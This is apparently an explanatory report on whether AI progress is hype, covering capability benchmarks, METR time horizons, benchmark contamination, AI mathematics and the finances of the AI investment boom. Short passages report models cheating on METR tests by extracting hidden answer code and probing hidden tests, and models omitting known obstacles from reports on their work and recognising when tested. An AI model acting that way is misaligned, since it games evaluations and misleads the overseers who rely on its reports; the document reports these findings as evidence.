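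As it played, Astra wrote notes in a compact shorthand that recorded objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize describes this as a symbolic world model. LeCun and Marcus can fairly say that such models are useful, but Astra is a general-purpose system that built them during play, without anyone programming the rules of each game.

Some evidence supports adding symbols by design. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without any neural network that solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, higher than either alone. The combined system scores far below the best language models but costs far less.

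We cannot tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from scaling, new training methods or practice on similar games. The scores also vary widely between models. Success on one kind of unfamiliar problem evidently does not guarantee success on another, since Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on version 1 in November 2026 but 2.55% on version 3.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

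Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that AGI need not be far away even if it requires something beyond language models. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Nine years had passed since Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. He therefore expected an equally important advance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three.

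The 25% follows if today is a random moment in the wait between two advances. Suppose t years have passed since the last advance and the whole wait will be T years. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within x years if T is at most t + x, which means that t/T is at least t/(t + x). The probability of this is

1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

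With t = 9 and x = 3, the answer is 3/12, or 25%. Laplace's rule, which Davidson used as a starting point for his AGI forecasts, gives 3/13, or 23%.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance the missing one has to match:

| Last advance of the required size | Years since then, in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 59 years |
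| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 16 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 9 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 2 years |

The dates are Alexander's, but he calculated figures only for the transformer and deep learning. ARC Prize ranks reasoning systems alongside LLMs, which would justify the last row.

Alexander's list also includes a long gap, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to the next comparable advance in 2010. In 1976, the formula would have given a 50% chance of such an advance by 1985 and a 21% chance of none before 2010. This one case therefore doesn't refute the formula, but it shows how little the formula rules out.

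Alexander thinks the law probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI can increasingly help them. On the other hand, an advance as important as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs, or AGI might need two. If advances arrive at a steady rate that gives a 25% chance of at least one in three years, the chance of at least two in that time is about 3%.

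A new idea would also take time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers they need. This argument may hold for an idea that works on existing text, but it is less convincing for LeCun's world models or Silver's learners, which need video and experience that nobody has yet collected.

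## What do tests and real work show about how capable AI is?

Researchers disagree about what today's AI systems lack, but they can measure what the systems already do. The most widely quoted measurements come from METR, which rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do them.

### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

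1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the successful times (using the geometric mean) to get each task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts every task several times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at tasks of any length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

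The curve has the form

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success at a task that takes people a time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

One task, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that matches payments made in different currencies and time zones. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took almost 24 hours on average.

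A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

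| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
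| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the range METR trusts |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not reported |

The first five rows come from an update that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected an error in its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Astra figure is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

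METR's January update put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. The rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months (about 110 days), so growth was still exponential.

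### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find where an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and had estimated how long people would take on the rest.

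A 50% success rate is also a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first published results as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply that β is about 0.58. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The seven-second figure is therefore an extrapolation, but it shows that a 50% horizon can be a poor guide to what a model can do reliably.

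Marcus made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when the Mythos result came out, and added that the tasks cover only software. He is right on both points. But the 80% horizon has also grown quickly, reaching about four hours for Mythos, so the improvement is not limited to success rates near 50%.

Some models also cheat on tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task, and in others it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how these attempts were counted. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

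### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Most other benchmarks have worse problems. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming, contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. A model changes the code, and the project's own tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

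That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI audited problems that models found hard, so the flaw rate among the other 362 is probably lower. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. This is contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Bad tests can lower a model's score by rejecting correct solutions, and contamination can raise it by letting the model recall a solution instead of working it out.

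Landgrebe and Smith use this audit in their case against benchmarks. They also compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination. When Pro was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored over 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that Pro's problems are also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't measure contamination alone.

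Researchers have found signs of contamination in other tests. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one wrong answer from each multiple-choice question and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the exact wording 57% of the time on one popular benchmark, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith cite, found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

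Writing new questions is a more direct check for contamination. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match an older public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading ones scored about the same on both sets. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not account for the leading models' ability to solve these problems.

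Companies can also raise their scores by choosing what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model there before a release. If 27 versions were equally good and a company published only the highest score, that score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Landgrebe and Smith see all these problems as cases of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

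Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 forum post, argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, because a small rise in score may reflect a large or tiny gain in ability. The same doubt applies to time horizons, which use hours instead of points, because moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may not be as hard as moving from 20 hours to 40.

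### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these faults because they have no known answers to leak. FrontierMath comes close, since the research group Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write its problems and kept most of them private. Tier 4, the hardest part, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and then solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved.

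The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's correction in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some answers originally marked wrong may have been correct. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions. Neither could plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%. But the test requires only a final answer, not a proof, and a model can sometimes reach a correct answer through a flawed argument.

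The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful work but not new mathematics.

Genuine solutions followed within months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had done so more or less autonomously. Google DeepMind researchers then tried a system on 700 problems marked open. Of the 200 proposed solutions that experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős meant, often because they exploited loose wording. The remaining 13 did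 answer it, but 8 of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The system produced new results, but specialists had to sort through many more wrong or useless answers to find them.

A proof assistant such as Lean can do much of this checking. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what the author claims and that the proof uses no improper assumptions. A claimed Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude, needs the same checks. Mowshowitz mentions it in *GPT-6.2 Astra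 and Sol* but had not yet examined it.

| Evidence | Could the answers have leaked? | Could the scoring be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, models have reproduced official solutions | Yes, some tests reject correct code |
| METR's tasks | Less likely, because METR keeps most of them private | Yes, if METR misses cheating |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Less likely, though OpenAI has access to many problems | Less likely since the June 2026 corrections |
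| New theorems with Lean proofs | Only if an overlooked paper contains the proof | Very unlikely, provided the formal statement is right |

The mathematical results in the last row are the strongest evidence against the idea that language models only repeat their training data. In mathematics, a computer can check the finished work, which is rare in other subjects.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

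Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2025 Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, as evidence that models fail on material absent from their training. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

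On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

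Critics soon found faults in the design. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the researchers required models to list every move, which for large towers would exceed the limit on answer length. When he asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models could write one. He also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles, which involve ferrying pairs of people in a small boat, had no solution, and the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them.

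A small, constant error rate can also make accuracy collapse on longer puzzles, which can look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the 127 moves for seven discs without an error in 88% of attempts, the 1,023 moves for ten discs in 36%, and the 4,095 moves for twelve discs in less than 2%.

Later work supported parts of both positions. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2025. Models solved river crossings with over 100 pairs once the puzzles all had solutions. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when allowed to solve it in stages, so the limit on answer length did not fully explain their difficulty. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disc puzzle into single moves and had copies of a model vote on each one, and the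 system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Meyerson's team supplied the procedure and the software that organised the votes, so the model didn't plan the solution. Their result shows that engineers can make an unreliable model reliable on a task they know how to break into small, checkable steps. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of whether models can solve new kinds of problems. Textbooks have explained it for decades, so the models that failed on long versions were working on a familiar puzzle.

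### Research and engineering work

Real work rarely comes with a known procedure. METR tested AI models on a task closer to real work, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two were Opus 4.8, which cut the training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1%. METR roughly estimated that human contributors needed 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work might have gained about 4%. The contest's organiser thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

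Kirgis and colleagues tested whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both of the agents' studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the difference between the agents' engineering and their research fits other evidence.

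METR reported the same weakness in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks without help:

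| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The figures could also understate the improvement if people give better agents harder jobs. Work that looks finished may still contain errors that take considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

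Using OpenAI's data, Naam estimates that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He gets about 9 minutes from similar data at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests and a general index of AI ability are 33 times higher than his OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than his Google figure.

Some of that gap arises because the two sets of figures count different people's hours. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's figures describe tasks its own researchers might have done. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. That would still leave a gap of three or four times. The rest is presumably because real work can involve unclear goals and results that only a person can judge. METR mostly leaves these out of its tasks so that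 software can score the work. In 2025 METR had people review code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed automatic tests, and none of it was ready to use without changes.

Agents can manage very large jobs when there is a good way to check the work. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used Claude to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The old program defined what the new one had to do, and its tests could catch many mistakes. Few large projects start with such a complete specification. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun, so it has an interest in presenting the rewrite as a success.

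A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no clear benefit from AI help in laboratory work. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. A model that answers biology questions well may therefore not help a beginner do laboratory work. The trial took place in mid-2025, so it doesn't show what current models could do.

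### How general and how reliable?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system general means something only for a stated set of tasks, a way of scoring them and a limit on resources. He proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. Such a small change matters only when the definition has a strict cut-off, because if scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the tasks change, the average moves by at most 0.01. By Majumdar's standard people aren't general in the abstract either, but his argument is a good reason to ask which tasks a score covers.

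Today's systems are general in the sense that one model can write software, prove theorems and learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but their ability is very uneven across that range. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at work other than software, including driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found that time horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, though the data was less reliable than for software.

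A newer test, SemiAnalysis's GDPx, published in November 2026, covers 11 fields of professional work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law. Companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks, so they had a commercial reason to make them hard. Safety filters also lowered some scores, though SemiAnalysis did not name law among the affected fields.

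AI's reliability has improved more slowly than the longest tasks it has completed suggest, and some of its failures are hard to detect. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests is less certain to match its behaviour in use.

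Failures matter less when they are easy to detect. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time, and anyone with a reliable check could pick out a success. A mathematician who uses Lean to check proofs is in roughly this position. A manager who has to read five reports to find a sound one may save no time. Extra attempts don't help with tasks that a model fails every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's tasks of around two hours.

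## Is AI following the course of earlier technology booms?

A machine can do useful work and still lose money for the people who paid for it. Many people who call AI hype are making a claim about money, and they usually support it by comparing AI with an earlier boom. The best-known such comparison is Gartner's hype cycle.

### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Since 1995, Gartner has drawn hype cycles, which chart expectations for a new technology over time. The technology first gets attention at an "innovation trigger" and rises to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then drops into a "trough of disillusionment", climbs a "slope of enlightenment" as early users learn what it is good for, and levels off on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner says that an innovation often completes the course in three to five years, though "some fall off along the way".

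The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that only a handful of technologies had moved along the curve roughly as Gartner drew it. According to a summary by the technology site TechRecipe, over 50 of the more than 200 technologies appeared only once, and a fifth of those that stayed longer disappeared without becoming mainstream.

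A technology can drop off the hype cycle chart and still succeed. Podcasts appeared on it only once and then became popular. Other technologies skipped the early stages. The technology writer David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the "slope of enlightenment", with no recorded peak.

The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment and then to wide use. Of all the technologies that go through disappointment, about six in ten never recover.

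Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023 and in the trough by 2025. We can predict little from that position because, according to The Economist's figures, most technologies in the trough do not recover and many successful ones were never in it. AI as a whole has also been through two winters that began more than ten years apart, which does not fit a single cycle of three to five years.

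### Two booms in technology that worked

A financial bubble and the failure of a technology can each happen without the other. A bubble leaves shares overpriced, while a technology fails when it can't do what its promoters promised or when people don't want it.

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845. In 1846 Parliament approved over 9,000 miles of new line, though companies never built about a third of it. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at around 7% of national income, because investors had bought many shares by instalments and still owed the rest. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their value and average dividends were below 3%. But passenger journeys rose from about 25 million in 1844 to about 70 million in 1850, and many of the lines stayed in use for the next century.

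The internet boom was similar. American telecoms companies invested over $500 billion after 1996, much of it borrowed, and laid optical fibre to carry traffic that they believed was doubling every hundred days. It was doubling about once a year. By 2002 less than 5% of the long-distance fibre was in use, and WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, had gone bankrupt. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. During the 2000s the number of internet users worldwide still grew from about 400 million to 2 billion, and later companies streamed video through fibre that bankrupt companies had laid.

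### Promised uses that did not arrive

Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and invested heavily in the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds where people would work and socialise. The division responsible, which also makes smart glasses, lost over $70 billion in the next five years. The headsets worked, but few people wanted to spend their time in virtual worlds. Internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal in 2022 showed that Meta's main one had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, against an original target of 500,000.

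Promoters of blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, expected it to replace the record-keeping of banks, ports and stock exchanges. The Australian stock exchange abandoned its blockchain project in 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. Maersk and IBM closed their blockchain shipping platform soon afterwards. Bitcoin still reached record prices later, so a rising market is not evidence that a technology is being used as promised.

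Nuclear power is harder to classify. In 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter", and twenty years later the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000. In 2000 the country had about 100, which supplied a fifth of its electricity. The technology worked, but construction costs rose and public opposition grew. AI could disappoint people in the same way if it is capable but too expensive or too unpopular to build at the planned scale.

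Use of the railways and the internet kept growing after investors lost money, unlike use of the metaverse. To judge which of these AI resembles, we have to look at who uses it and whether they pay enough to cover its cost.

### AI's revenue and spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI data centres. That total, counted by the Financial Times and reported by Tom's Hardware, was 77% above the previous year's spending. It equals a little over 2% of US national income, a larger share than telecoms investment at its peak around 2000 but far smaller than railway investment in 1847.

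Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%. Operating costs were $17.5 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit the previous quarter. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, so these probably are too.

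Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose mainly because the company had become more valuable (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026).

Anthropic's commitments are a more serious concern. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, with half due before December 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay for the computing it has already committed to buy.

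OpenAI's finances are less certain because it has not published accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an audited statement for 2025 that leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and was verified by the Financial Times. According to the statement, OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and took in $13.07 billion, or about $2.60 spent for every dollar of revenue. In December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter (The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026)).

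### Circular financing

Some of the industry's revenue comes from its own investors. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which then spends the money on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker, did something similar around 2000 when it promised customers about $8 billion in loans to buy its products. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost the loans and the sales.

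The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 circular AI deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that investors supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a company that received the money got into trouble, its backers could expect less revenue, their shares in it would lose value, and the debt would be less secure. Wu called this a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

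The IMF was less worried in October 2025, when its chief economist said that investors were funding the boom mainly with equity rather than loans (Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report). In April 2026 the IMF still thought circular financing had a modest effect on financial stability. But the companies that run the largest data centres have since become heavy borrowers, and now account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024 (The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*).

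Circular deals can be legitimate, and everyone gets paid if the AI company later earns enough from outside customers. Anthropic's customers appear to be mostly outsiders, but its suppliers also own shares in it. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other chip or cloud companies bought $26 billion of its shares privately when it listed, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

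### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an IPO (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares closed the first day 17% above that price (Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)).

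Six days later they traded as low as $73.85. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that an index of chip makers had by then fallen more than 43% from its June record. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which borrows to build data centres and rents them out, yielded almost 18%, which means investors saw a real danger of not being repaid. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was briefly 20% below its October peak.

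Prices then partly recovered. *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic was at $110.76 by 1 December, although Nvidia was still about 34% below its record. Even after another bad day on 4 December, the chip index was up 32% for the year. So far, the fall has been sharp but much smaller than the collapse of 2000 to 2002, and it followed a steep rise.

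Investors and reporters blamed the fall in tech stocks on circular financing, rising interest rates, new tariffs, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and Democratic gains in the US midterm elections. The elections mattered because many Democrats want to limit data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk (The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026)). These reports also mention doubts that AI spending will pay off, but none attributes the fall to a discovery that the models were less capable than people thought.

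### Who uses AI, and is the capacity idle?

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying. No earlier technology reached so many people within three years, though ChatGPT had the advantage that its users already owned phones and computers.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms that reported using AI in regular Census Bureau surveys had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Most American firms are small, and the surveys count a firm as a user however little it uses AI. Spending by large customers has grown much faster. Over 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)).

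Most of the fibre-optic cable of 2000 lay unused, but Anthropic says in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic has a reason to say this because it is selling shares, but its accounts support the claim. It bought $5 billion of short-term computing in one quarter at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. This doesn't show that other companies' data centres are equally busy, or that there will be enough demand for the data centres due in 2028.

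| | British railways, 1840s | Internet and telecoms, around 2000 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment at its height | about 7% of national income | about 1% of US national income | over 2% of US national income, at four companies |
| Growth in use | passenger journeys nearly tripled in six years | users rose fivefold in ten years | US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months |
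| Use of new capacity | a third of approved lines never built | under 5% of long-distance fibre in use | Anthropic reports a shortage |
| Returns to investors | dividends under 3% | many bankruptcies | revenue growing fast, OpenAI with large losses in 2025 |
| Fall in shares | about two-thirds | 78% (Nasdaq) | over 43% (chip makers), partly recovered |

AI hardware also has a shorter life than railways or fibre, which would matter after a crash. It lasts only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). A machine that costs $100 and lasts five years has to earn $20 a year to recover its price, before electricity and interest, while a railway line that costs the same and lasts fifty years has to earn only $2. Builders of fibre and railways could wait for customers, or leave something useful to whoever bought them out. Idle AI chips would lose most of their value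 within a few years, though the buildings and power connections would last longer.

### Has output risen?

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed businesses for *The state of AI in 2026*. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The total gain could still have grown, because the survey didn't measure the size of the effect. But if AI were quickly transforming business, more companies should have noticed an effect by now.

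Self-reports can also be wrong. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools and people's skill with them have improved since then, so the 19% no longer describes current AI, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

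Programmers do produce more with newer tools, but less of the increase reaches users. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase (MIT Sloan reported their study in September 2026). Simple arithmetic can explain most of the first gap. If a fraction s of the work behind a release is coding, and coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, then output is multiplied by

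1/((1 − s) + s/2.8)

With s = 0.36, this comes to 1.30, a 30% rise. The remaining work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is safe to release, limits the gain until AI speeds that up too. The downloads are more worrying for AI's promoters, because extra software that nobody uses adds little to the economy.

More code can also slow down later work. In 2025 Hao He and colleagues compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters added far more code at first, but the difference faded within a few months. Their code remained more complex and kept triggering more automatic warnings, which probably made later changes slower.

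### The productivity J-curve

Economists suggest that large investments may produce small gains because companies rarely benefit from a major technology until they have reorganised around it. American factories at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after electric motors went on sale, when engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

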